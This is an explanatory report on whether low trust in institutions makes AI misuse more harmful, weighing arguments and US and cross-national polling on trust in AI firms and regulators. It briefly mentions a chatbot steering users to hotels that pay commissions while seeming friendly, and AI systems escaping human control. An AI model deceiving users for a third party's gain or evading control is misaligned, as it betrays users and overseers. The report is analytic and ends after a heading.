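# Does low trust in institutions make the misuse of AI more dangerous? The arguments and the public-opinion evidence

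## What it means for low trust to amplify the misuse of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) lets people cheaply do work that used to take skill, money or many workers, such as imitating a voice or searching the records of a whole population. Some people misuse it, and several writers argue that AI does more harm in societies where people do not trust their leaders, companies, media or one another. The argument is especially relevant to the United States, where trust in the federal government has fallen a long way since the mid-1960s.

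Wang (2026), in *AI Arrived at the Worst Possible Moment*, states the claim very broadly, saying that people are building AI "atop the most fractured trust landscape in modern memory." Saunders, in *The United States Has Become a Low-Trust Society*, sees the danger in AI "layered onto already-weak institutional trust" and suggests that distrust makes failures worse because people in a low-trust society take an institution's failure as proof that the whole system is corrupt, while people in a high-trust society treat it as a fault to repair. Leibner (2026), in *Trust Is the Missing Ingredient in the AI Revolution*, describes AI as compounding an older erosion of trust, which began when restructuring and outsourcing led employees to discount their employers' promises.

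These arguments are about AI in general. Saunders worries mainly about lost jobs, inequality and concentrated decision-making, and Leibner warns of public resistance and wasted investment. Their arguments are not enough to show that distrust makes the deliberate abuse of AI worse.

### How strangers come to rely on one another

In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023) distinguishes the trust people place in a friend, whose character they know, from the trust they place in strangers, whose behaviour they can only predict. Four things make people behave reliably: their morals, concern for their reputation, the law, and security technologies that limit what they can do. Morals and reputation depend on some connection between people, but laws and security technologies can cover millions who have none. An airline passenger who knows nothing about the pilot relies on a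 system that puts trained and rested pilots in cockpits, and a diner relies on the health code in the same way. Schneier concedes that rules that work at scale take little account of context and can build in prejudice.

An AI assistant, like an airline or a restaurant, is a service that a company runs for profit. But Schneier expects people to mistake it for a friend because it converses. A user who asks a chatbot for a hotel may get the best deal or the hotel that paid the AI company a commission, and the chatbot's friendly manner makes the difference hard to notice. Search engines and shopping sites already have this conflict of interest. Schneier thinks AI will be worse because people ascribe human qualities to anything that talks, and because a personal assistant needs to know far more about its user than a search engine does. He proposes regulating the companies through transparency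 rules, penalties large enough to matter, and a legal duty to act in the user's interest like the one that binds doctors and lawyers.

This account partly supports the low-trust argument. If strangers can rely on one another because of laws and enforcement, people whose government cannot provide these are exposed to anyone who uses AI against them. But the user in the hotel example was harmed by trusting too much, since a more suspicious customer would have checked the price elsewhere.

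### Trust, trustworthiness and misuse

Institutional trust is people's willingness to rely on bodies such as government, courts, police, media and companies to act competently and in their interest. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026), a paper on generative AI in Denmark and Romania, uses Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on that party's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. These three judgments can differ. For example, someone may think the police are highly able but doubt their integrity, and would then have more reason to worry about a face-recognition system that works well than about one that works badly.

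Heavy use of a service is also poor evidence that its users trust it, because use is not always willing. Schneier points out that people often rely on the local police, or on a dominant company, because they have no alternative.

An institution is trustworthy if it is competent, honest and answerable, whatever people believe about it. Algan's *Trust and social capital* reviews theories of trust, one of which treats it as a belief about trustworthiness. Such a belief can be mistaken, so people may trust an institution more or less than it deserves.

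Interpersonal trust is the belief that most other people, including strangers, can be relied on. Survey researchers use the term this way, but Schneier uses it for trust between friends and calls trust in strangers "social trust." Trust in most people is also partly a judgment about institutions. Algan explains that people who think strong enforcement deters cheating are more likely to trust others.

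Misuse is harm that people cause by using an AI system wrongfully. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the examples of automated fraud, human rights violations, harmful fake images and the identification of dangerous toxins. The term excludes accidents and cases in which an AI system acts against its user's intentions. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on ways that very capable AI could lead to disaster, also separates misuse from systems that escape human control, but it puts the seizure of power by a few people under a separate heading. By the definition above, though, a government that uses AI against its political opponents commits misuse, because people chose the harm and the system did what they asked.

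### How surveys measure trust

Researchers measure trust mostly through surveys, and the wording of the questions varies a good deal. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, asks people how much they trust the national government on a scale from 0, "not at all", to 10, "completely". The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) counts answers from 6 to 10 as high or moderately high trust, 5 as neutral, and 0 to 4 as low or no trust. On average across 33 member countries in 2025, 40% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government, and 43% had low or no trust.

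Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion poll, asks people to choose between "tend to trust" and "tend not to trust", so a person who would have picked the middle of a numerical scale has to choose one. In the United States, the usual figure comes from the Pew Research Center, which counts the people who trust the government in Washington to do the right thing "just about always" or "most of the time". The same public could look moderately trusting on one measure and deeply distrustful on another.

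The choice of institution matters as much. People in the OECD survey trust the police, courts and armed forces most, and they trust local government and the civil service more than the national government. A country with "low trust" may therefore be one where people distrust the national government but trust the courts. To measure trust in other people, the OECD's guidelines recommend asking respondents how much they trust "most people", again on a scale from 0 to 10. In an older World Values Survey question, respondents choose between saying that most people can be trusted and that "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". These answers are not quite opposites, since a person can trust most people and still be careful in dealing with them.

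It is also hard to establish that the questions measure trust at all. Statisticians call this validity, and *The accuracy of measures of institutional trust in household surveys* treats it as harder to test than whether a question gives consistent results. One check is whether the answers correlate as expected with other social and economic conditions across countries. This is slightly circular for anyone studying trust and harm, because their argument has to explain correlations of that sort.

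### What "low trust" can refer to

In the general claim, "low trust" covers at least three situations. People may doubt their institutions, the institutions may not deserve trust, or rivals, such as competing AI companies or hostile governments, may distrust each other.

Public doubt is an opinion that surveys can track, and it can persist after an institution improves. In Greece, the share of people who tended to trust the national government fell from more than 50% in 2004 to 7% in 2012, during the economic crisis, and its later peaks in 2015 and 2020 were no higher than 37%. Unemployment fell from 16% in 2020 to 8.5% in 2025, and the OECD now ranks Greece among the countries with the strongest anti-corruption strategies. The OECD suggests that trust lags behind performance. That is plausible, but Greeks may also be judging something the rankings don't measure, since only 50–51% were satisfied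 with administrative services in both 2023 and 2025.

Much of the writing on AI and power is about institutions that do not deserve trust, which is a different problem from low trust. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, call AI "a power-enhancing technology" whose effect depends on who holds it. Their example is a US government programme that rewards vendors for using AI to reject "wasteful" requests for medical care quickly. They note that the same software could speed up approvals. The patient's care depends on the policy and the people behind it, whether or not the patient trusts them.

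Public doubt and poor institutions need not go together. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues expect AI's effects to fall disproportionately on countries with long-standing vulnerabilities. They count both weak state institutions and high trust in technology among these, so on their view a population can be at risk because it trusts technology too readily.

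Distrust between rivals is a separate issue from public opinion and the quality of government. It drives what the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls a paradox. Scraps from the Loft's *AI and the Paradox of Trust* records his argument that AI developers say they must hurry because they cannot trust their human competitors, yet expect to be able to trust the superintelligent machines they are building.

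The distinction matters because the remedies conflict. Explaining a sound institution's work better may help if people doubt it undeservedly, but persuading people to trust a corrupt institution makes abuse easier. The same conflict arises over access to AI. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* observes that restricting the strongest systems to governments and other trusted parties may reduce some dangers, but that fear of concentrated power is a reason to spread access widely. Which danger is greater depends on whether those parties deserve the trust.

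### When harm counts as amplified

The amplification claim is that the misuse of AI adds more harm where trust is low than where it is high. This is stronger than saying that low-trust places suffer more harm, since they may have suffered more before AI arrived.

An invented example of two countries of equal size shows the difference. In the high-trust country, people commit 2 serious abuses of some kind each year, and AI raises the number to 4. In the low-trust country, the number is 10 before AI, and the table shows three possible outcomes after it.

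| Invented case | Before AI | With AI | Extra abuses | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High-trust country | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Low-trust country, small rise | 10 | 12 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Low-trust country, middling rise | 10 | 16 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Low-trust country, large rise | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |

If abuses in the low-trust country rise from 10 to 12, AI has added two abuses in each country, and the low-trust country is worse off only because it started worse off. If they rise from 10 to 20, AI has doubled abuses in both countries. The ratio between the countries is unchanged, but the low-trust country has ten extra abuses while the high-trust country has two.

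Whether that is amplification depends on whether we count extra abuses or proportional growth. By the first measure, distrust amplifies the harm if AI adds more abuses per year in the low-trust country than in the high-trust one. By the second, it does so if AI multiplies the yearly number by more in the low-trust country. The rise from 10 to 16 is amplification by the first measure but not the second. In this example, both measures show amplification only if the low-trust country ends above 20.

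Which scale to use depends on the purpose. A government deciding where to send investigators should care about the number of extra abuses, because each has victims. A researcher asking whether distrust changes the effect of AI has reason to look at the ratio. If AI doubles abuse in every country, the increase is bigger in the low-trust country because it had more abuse to begin with, and the question becomes why it did.

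Kentaro Toyama, who studies technology and social change, has proposed a "Law of Amplification" that resembles this picture of AI as a multiplier. He argues that technology amplifies the human forces already present (University of Michigan School of Information, *Toyama*, 2023). His example is face recognition, which helps responsible police departments catch suspects but leads sloppy officials to arrest innocent people. These departments differ in their conduct, so the law is about trustworthiness and leaves open whether public distrust adds to the danger.

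### Where distrust could act

Misuse of AI does lasting harm when someone attempts it, the attempt succeeds, it causes damage, and nobody corrects the damage. Distrust might affect each of these four steps.

- **Attempt:** people who believe that everyone else cheats may feel freer to cheat, and rivals who expect the worst of each other may strike first.
- **Success:** people who ignore official warnings may be easier to deceive, although general suspicion may also make them harder to fool.
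- **Damage:** one faked recording or wrongful arrest may do wider damage if the public reads it as proof that the whole system is rotten.
- **Correction:** an abuse may go unpunished if nobody believes the court, newspaper or auditor that exposes it.

Lasting harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the damage each success does, times the share of that damage left uncorrected. Because these factors multiply, small effects compound. If distrust raised each factor by 20%, total harm would roughly double (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.07). But if distrust made people suspicious enough to halve the share of attempts that succeed, while raising the other three factors by 20%, total harm would fall by about 14%. These percentages are invented, but they show why evidence about one factor cannot establish whether distrust increases total harm, and how distrust could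 even reduce it.

Whether low trust makes the misuse of AI more or less dangerous also depends on whom people distrust. Courts, free media, elections and auditors are checks on power, meaning they can stop or punish people who abuse authority. Distrust of a police chief may start an inquiry into how the force uses face recognition, but the chief may be able to ignore its findings if people distrust the judges. A survey that asked only about "the government" would record both kinds of distrust as low trust.

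### Corruption as a confounder

Distrust might not be the cause even if researchers found more AI misuse in low-trust countries and a steeper rise since AI arrived. A confounder, a third factor that produces both low trust and more harm, could make one look like the cause of the other.

Corruption could cause both low trust and misuse. Where officials take bribes, people have good reason to distrust them. The same officials may sell personal data to fraudsters, or drop the case against a friend who used AI to blackmail someone. Trust would be low and misuse high even if distrust had no effect on misuse. In that case, a campaign that raised trust would not reduce misuse.

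In the OECD data, 28% of people who named corruption as one of their country's three most important issues had high or moderately high trust in the national government, compared with 40% of the population overall. A difference remained after adjusting for country, personal finances, trust in other people, satisfaction with some public services and whether the respondent had voted for a governing party. However, these figures measure concern about corruption, and people who already distrust the government may be quicker to suspect it of taking bribes, so the data cannot show whether the concern or the distrust came first.

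AI may also lower trust. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* argues that the threat to democracy is a steady erosion of institutional trust. If so, low trust would be partly a result of AI's harms. Algan gives a similar warning about wealth. Richer countries have more trust in their institutions, but income may raise trust as well as trust raising income. To separate these possibilities, researchers need cases in which trust and trustworthiness diverged, or an event that changed public opinion of an institution while its conduct stayed the same.

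## What Americans say about AI companies, government and political leaders

Most Americans have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, or in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026, 67% said this of the government, up from 62% in 2024, and 59% said it of companies, the same share as in 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

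The national figures moved so little partly because Republicans and Democrats moved a long way in opposite directions.

### The partisan reversal

In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, Republicans had more doubts than Democrats about government regulation of AI, but by February 2026, a year into Donald Trump's second term, Democrats had more doubts than Republicans.

Answers to a broader question, about trust in information from federal agencies, changed even more. AP-NORC (2026) compares answers from 2024 with those of 1,036 adults surveyed between 29 July and 10 August 2026. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the survey through their joint polling centre. USAFacts, a nonpartisan organisation that publishes government data, paid for the study and worked on it with the pollsters.

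The table shows these answers beside the party figures from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), which include independents who lean towards a party. The Pew rows show a lack of confidence, while the AP-NORC row shows trust.

| Question | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center) | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
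| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center) | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |
| At least moderate trust in information from federal agencies (AP-NORC) | 26% | 49% | 72% | 41% |

Much of this depends on which party holds the presidency. In the party that held the White House, 54% lacked confidence in AI regulation in 2024 and 61% in 2026, an average of 57.5%. In the party out of power, the figures were 70% and 74%, an average of 72%. By this rough estimate, being out of power adds about 15 points to the share of a party that lacks confidence. The same calculation gives a 27-point difference for trust in federal information.

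But most of the doubt about AI regulation doesn't depend on who is in office. In both 2024 and 2026, more than half of the president's own party lacked confidence. The doubt also grew between those years, by 7 points in the president's party and 4 points in the other. This may reflect a real decline in the standing of government, or a difference between the parties, since the president's party was Democratic in 2024 and Republican in 2026, and Republicans may be warier of regulators under any president.

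Party loyalty alone doesn't explain the partisan part of the change, because a new president also changes what the government does. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, note that Trump has resisted slowing AI development for fear of losing ground to China. A Democrat who wants strict rules therefore has a reason to lose confidence apart from party loyalty. The Republican shift is harder to interpret. Some Republicans may think that effective regulation means light regulation, and others may be expressing approval of the president.

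People judge institutions partly by their own interests, so a Republican and a Democrat could disagree about the same government and both be right about how well it serves their aims. The accuracy of its inflation figures doesn't depend on anyone's aims, which makes the AP-NORC result the better evidence of partisanship. Agencies publish many of the same statistics under every president, and it is hard to see how their quality could have justified a 23-point rise in trust among Republicans and a 31-point fall among Democrats within two years.

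Even so, trust in federal information fell overall. In *State of the Facts 2026* (Torres, 2026), the share of adults with a great deal or quite a bit of trust dropped from 26% to 18% for information on inflation and the cost of living, from 25% to 15% for jobs and unemployment, and from 22% to 13% for elections and politics. Republicans now lead Democrats by 8 points on the general trust question. But the survey's margin of error was 4.1 points for all adults and is larger for each party, so the lead may be due to chance, and the two parties may now be about equally distrustful.

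Opinions of companies moved in the same partisan directions, even though companies are not elected. The parties were almost level in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats were 12 points more doubtful than Republicans. One explanation is that people now associate the AI industry with Trump's side. Axios (2026) quotes John Gerzema, head of The Harris Poll, who says that AI firms other than Anthropic have "all shifted to the right" in its survey of corporate reputations. Another explanation is that people worry more about companies when they distrust those who are supposed to supervise them. Pew's two questions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

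### Trump, the parties and elections

Americans rate political leaders poorly on AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, in which 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI. Ortutay and Sanders put disapproval at 67%. The Democrats had little advantage in the same poll, with 23% trusting the Democratic Party to do a better job on AI, 21% trusting the Republican Party more, and 39% trusting neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped, and roughly three in ten said neither was.

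The "neither" answers are a useful check on the partisan story. If trust only tracked who held office, Democrats would at least trust Democrats.

How partisan the public looks also depends on whether a question names a politician. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens from 17 February to 20 March 2026. Its report, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), includes a question on whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump, who beat her in 2024. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. The centre stresses that this 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and that 22% in each party thought Harris would have done about the same. That emphasis is fair when AI is compared with immigration, where the gap was 75 points, but a 65-point gap is still very large.

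The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank to 24 points on the same survey's question about whether the government had done enough to regulate AI, which mentioned no politician. Overall, 65% of respondents said "too little", including 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans, and only 8% said "too much". Many people evidently hold this view while doubting that the government would regulate well, since the Pew survey that recorded those doubts took place in the same weeks.

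Distrust also extends to elections, a check on power. AP-NORC found that 34% of Americans had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in government certifications to give accurate information about the outcome of the 2026 midterm elections, 33% had moderate trust, and 32% had little or none. It also found that 46% were extremely or very concerned that the federal government would publicly discredit election results. These worries matter more for the argument about misuse than a president's approval rating does, because a public that doubts election results has lost a means of removing leaders who abuse their power. But the worry about discrediting results concerns the government's conduct, so it would be odd to treat it as only a symptom of excessive distrust.

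### AI companies and the people who run them

Americans trust the leaders of AI companies no more than they trust politicians. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 74% of adults had "not so much" trust in these leaders or none at all, including 45% who chose "none at all". Another 21% had some trust, and 3% had a lot.

Each year, Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The question covers companies that buy AI systems, such as insurers and employers, as well as the companies that build them. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025. The drop ended two years of slow improvement. The national change is small, but trust among adults under 30 fell from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at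 all rose from 29% to 41%.

In Gallup's polling, Republicans remain the political group that trusts the industry most, but their trust fell from 41% to 35% in a year when their own party held the presidency. This was the largest drop of any political group. The Gallup and Pew results could both be right, since Republican opinion may have improved soon after the 2024 election and then worsened.

Young adults also have little trust in individual AI executives. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs*, describes a CNBC and Generation Lab poll that asked over 1,000 people aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". Of nine executives, Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best, with 35% trusting him. Palantir's Alex Karp did worst, with 81% choosing "don't trust", and 69% chose the same for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

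It is doubtful that so many people have a settled view of Altman. In a January 2026 poll for an advocacy group, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), 44% of respondents either didn't know or had no opinion of him, compared with 18% for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Another 26% viewed Altman favourably and 30% unfavourably. Young people may know him better than older people do. But someone who has barely heard of an executive can reasonably answer that they don't trust him, so a "don't trust" figure can reflect either dislike or unfamiliarity.

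The same problem affects questions about "AI companies". Researchers at Caltech found that men were more likely than women to have heard of AI firms, by 8.5 percentage points for OpenAI and about 12 points for Anthropic and xAI. Awareness of the AI firms also differed by party, but there were no major partisan differences for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. So respondents may be judging different companies, such as OpenAI or Meta.

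Pollsters also differ in whether they ask about trust. On 13 November 2026, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans to judge leaders' character. A person could think an executive is honest and still not want to rely on his company, for example because its investors can replace him.

### Why surveys disagree

One well-known result seems to contradict all this. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent oversight of AI, surveyed 2,036 people between 28 August and 4 September 2025. According to the summary in Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), 50% trusted technology companies on AI governance and only 35% trusted the federal government.

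The 35% figure needs correcting because, in the body of the report, it is the share who trusted "elected officials in Washington", while 42% trusted federal agencies. Agencies are the closer match for Pew's question, since they would do most of the regulating. They are also the fairer comparison for companies, and using their figure cuts the companies' lead from 15 points to 8.

Fathom asked how much people trusted each body "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails", and 42% distrusted technology companies while 49% distrusted federal agencies. The corresponding Pew figures are 59% and 67%. In both surveys, distrust of government was 7 or 8 points higher than distrust of companies, but Pew's figures were 17 or 18 points higher than Fathom's.

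The answer scales can't explain much of that difference, because both pollsters count people who said "not too much" or none. The wording may explain more. Pew asked whether companies would develop and use AI responsibly, which covers everything they do with it, while Fathom asked a narrower question that presupposes proper guardrails. Answers to other questions suggest that the samples or the rest of the questionnaires also differed. Fathom's respondents were more excited than concerned about AI, by 36% to 33%. In the Pew survey, people who expected AI to be bad for society outnumbered those who expected it to be good, by 40% to 16%. These questions aren't the same either, but that is a big difference in mood for surveys six months apart.

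Fathom's result is also hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's 24% and Gallup's 27%, which combine "a lot" and "some" as Fathom's does. Some of the gap comes from asking about leaders, or about all businesses, rather than AI companies. Still, the claim that half of Americans trust AI companies has support from one survey, while several others count against it.

Answers also depend on which bodies a poll lists. When Fox News made voters choose who should oversee AI in December 2025, the technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). In total, 61% chose some part of government but split over which, so the industry's lead doesn't show that the public prefers self-regulation. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, offered a longer list that included scientific bodies. Companies came fourth,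 behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

Groups with a policy aim often pay for these polls, and the questions can reflect that aim. Fathom proposes that independent organisations should verify AI systems. The most trusted option in its poll, at 56%, was "independent subject matter experts, including those from groups representing the public interest", a description few people would object to. The Tech Oversight Project reminded respondents that Trump had hosted technology executives at a White House dinner, then asked whether such events gave companies "undue influence" or let policymakers hear industry's concerns, and 42% chose "undue influence".

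A sponsor's aim doesn't make its result false. According to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters chose mandatory safety standards whenever that was one of the options. The institute wants such standards, so caution is sensible. But Quinnipiac, a university pollster, found 86% in favour of making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Its question mentions a cost, which if anything should have lowered support. (A respondent who agrees to this still hasn't said what they would give up for it.)

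### Questions about pace and survival

Different pollsters get unusually similar results when they ask about the speed of AI development. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 64% said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow. Pew's February figures were 63%, 19% and 2%, with 16% not sure. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so its respondents had less opportunity to say they were undecided, and some who would otherwise have said "not sure" probably chose one of the milder answers.

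The party split is less steady. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said "too fast", a gap of 5 points. In the later AP-NORC poll, the gap was 22 points, 76% to 54%. Between the two polls, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown and Trump rejected it. His rejection may have influenced Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. In that poll, from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. These results don't prove the explanation, because the polls also differed in wording and samples.

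The wording of a poll question can greatly change how worried Americans appear to be about human extinction. Quinnipiac found in September that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". When YouGov asked about concern that a technology "will cause" the end of the human race, 41% were concerned. YouGov's question should have drawn more concern because it covered nuclear weapons and engineered diseases as well as AI. But a person can worry that AI "could potentially" threaten survival without thinking it likely. Quinnipiac's poll also followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised its figure.

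Asking for a forecast lowers the number again. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Over nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters, left AI out of their top two. It seems more probable that these people don't use "likely" as a forecaster would than that they are calm about extinction, which is a reason to be wary of reading any single poll on AI risk literally.

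Offering a middle option also affects the results. Gallup found that 39% thought AI did more harm than good, while 52% said it did equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac's September figures give no middle category, and 53% chose more harm while 34% chose more good. The comparison isn't a clean test, because Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives and Gallup asked about society. Still, whether a poll finds that a majority of Americans think AI is harmful depends heavily on whether they could say "both".

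### Rising use alongside low trust

Americans use AI more each year but remain suspicious of it. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though Pew changed the question. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard of chatbots, and asked whether they had "ever used" one. About a quarter of adults now use one daily. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share using AI daily for personal activities rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, and the share never using it for them fell from 51% to 38%.

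AP-NORC put daily chatbot use at 11% in summer 2026, up from 6% in 2024 but less than half of Pew's figure from a few months earlier. The AP-NORC survey was mainly about how people get and judge information, so respondents may not have counted using a chatbot to write emails. Both pollsters found a clear rise, and that trend is more reliable than either estimate of daily use.

National averages can suggest that people use AI despite distrusting it, when the users and the distrusters could be different people. In the Pew survey, 49% used chatbots and 59% lacked confidence in AI companies, so the overlap could be as small as 8% of adults (49 + 59 − 100). A Quinnipiac poll from March 2026 gives stronger evidence of overlap. According to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, only 27% of its 1,397 respondents had never used AI. Texas Scorecard (2026)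 reports that 76% thought they could trust AI "hardly ever" or "only some of the time". If 73% had used AI and 76% had these doubts, then at least 49% of adults had used AI and also doubted it.

One good reason people use something they don't trust is that it helps them. In the Pew survey, 30% of all adults said that chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said that chatbots hurt it. Since only 49% of adults used chatbots, about six in ten users saw a benefit. People can find a chatbot useful while doubting the company's motives, just as a driver can distrust an oil company and still buy petrol.

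Many of the tasks also carry little risk. Pew found that 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information, 25% for fun and 10% for emotional support. Medical advice, which 20% sought, carries more risk. Someone who trusts AI "only some of the time" may be using it sensibly if they can tell when to trust it, but Torres reports that only 20% of adults found it easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate.

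People have little choice about some of their AI use. Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, and 60% of adults told Pew that they read them. In Fathom's survey, 58% named search engines among the places they were most likely to encounter AI, compared with 41% for dedicated AI apps. As with Schneier's example of the local police, such use is weak evidence of trust. Low confidence in a company may also do little to keep people away from its products.

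Younger adults use AI more than older adults, but so far they do not trust it more. Pew found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. People who use these systems a lot may see their faults more clearly, and younger adults also have longer careers ahead of them to lose.

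### What opinion polls cannot show about misuse

Americans worry about misuse. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. In the Pew survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. YouGov found that 76% were concerned about technology's effects on government surveillance.

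These surveys don't measure how much misuse takes place. A fraud victim may never learn that the voice on the phone was synthetic, and someone the police wrongly flag may never learn that software was involved. The most successful abuses are therefore the least likely to show up in a survey, and concern can stay flat while misuse grows. Concern can also rise while misuse falls, because one widely reported case can frighten millions of people it didn't affect.

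Polls also don't measure the four steps, from attempt to correction, at which distrust could affect harm. A finding that 67% of Americans lack confidence in AI regulation is equally compatible with a country where regulators are weak and misuse is common and one where suspicious citizens catch most misuse.

Researchers could combine the partisan reversal with other data to test whether distrust of federal agencies makes people easier to deceive, for instance because they ignore official warnings about scams. After 2024, trust in federal information rose sharply among Republicans and fell sharply among Democrats, while both groups lived under the same government and faced many of the same fraudsters. If distrust does make people easier to deceive, losses to AI-assisted fraud should have grown faster among Democrats than among Republicans. To check this, researchers would need records of who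 lost money to such fraud, matched to party and adjusted for age, income and internet use. They would still learn little about abuse by the government itself, because its conduct changed in the same years as the public's opinion of it.

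## How trust in AI and its overseers differs between countries

People in emerging economies report much more trust in AI than people in advanced ones. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025 for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG (*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, 2025). In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. The share was highest in Nigeria (79%) and lowest in Finland (25%).

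"Emerging" is the International Monetary Fund's label, and it covers rich countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as well as poorer ones such as India and Nigeria. "Trust" meant willingness to rely on what an AI system produces and to give it personal information. A person can trust the technology in this way without trusting whoever runs it.

A separate question asked how much confidence people had in various organisations to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. The table gives the share with moderate or high confidence.

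| Organisation | Emerging economies | Advanced economies | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Universities and research institutions | 88% | 85% | 3 |
| Healthcare institutions | 80% | 78% | 2 |
| Large technology companies | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Other commercial organisations | 75% | 60% | 15 |
| National government | 65% | 58% | 7 |

The two groups of countries differ mainly in their confidence in companies. Their confidence in universities and hospitals is nearly the same, and the difference for government is fairly small. These figures include people with even "moderate" confidence. Only 26% of people in advanced economies had high confidence in their government.

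Confidence varied widely between countries. In Norway, Singapore, India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and China, between 65% and 90% of respondents had at least moderate confidence in their government. In 13 other countries, including the United States, Japan, Italy, Greece and Slovakia, at least half had low confidence. More than 90% of respondents in China, Nigeria, India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had at least moderate confidence in large technology companies, compared with 46% in New Zealand.

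Trust in AI can differ greatly from trust in those who oversee it, as it does in Nigeria. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey that asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. Only 46% of Nigerians trusted Nigeria, while 79% trusted the United States and the same share trusted China. On this evidence, Nigerians combine great enthusiasm for AI with doubts about their own state, so calling Nigeria a "high-trust" country is unclear without saying what Nigerians trust.

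### Where the United States ranks

The United States came last of 30 countries for trust in its own government to regulate AI responsibly, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in March and April 2025. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to do this, compared with an average of 54% and a high of 81% in Singapore. Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%) were so close to the United States that chance could have decided which country came last.

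Pew asked a similar question in the same months and got a better result for the United States. Poushter and colleagues found that 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, more than in Japan (41%), Italy (37%), Brazil (36%), Argentina (33%) or Greece (22%), which wasn't in the Ipsos poll. The United States is near the bottom in both surveys, but its last place in the Ipsos poll depends on which countries took part and how the question was worded.

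The wording of the questions probably affects the results a lot. Ipsos asked about "government" and Pew about the respondent's country, and many people who dislike their current leaders may still trust their country. In Pew's separate American surveys of 2024 and 2026, more than 60% lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. Between those surveys, in March 2025, only 47% had little or no trust in "the U.S." to regulate it. Americans may have briefly become more trusting after the change of president, but the difference in wording is a simpler explanation for a dip that large.

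Pew also asked about foreign regulators. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

### High confidence where checks on power are weak

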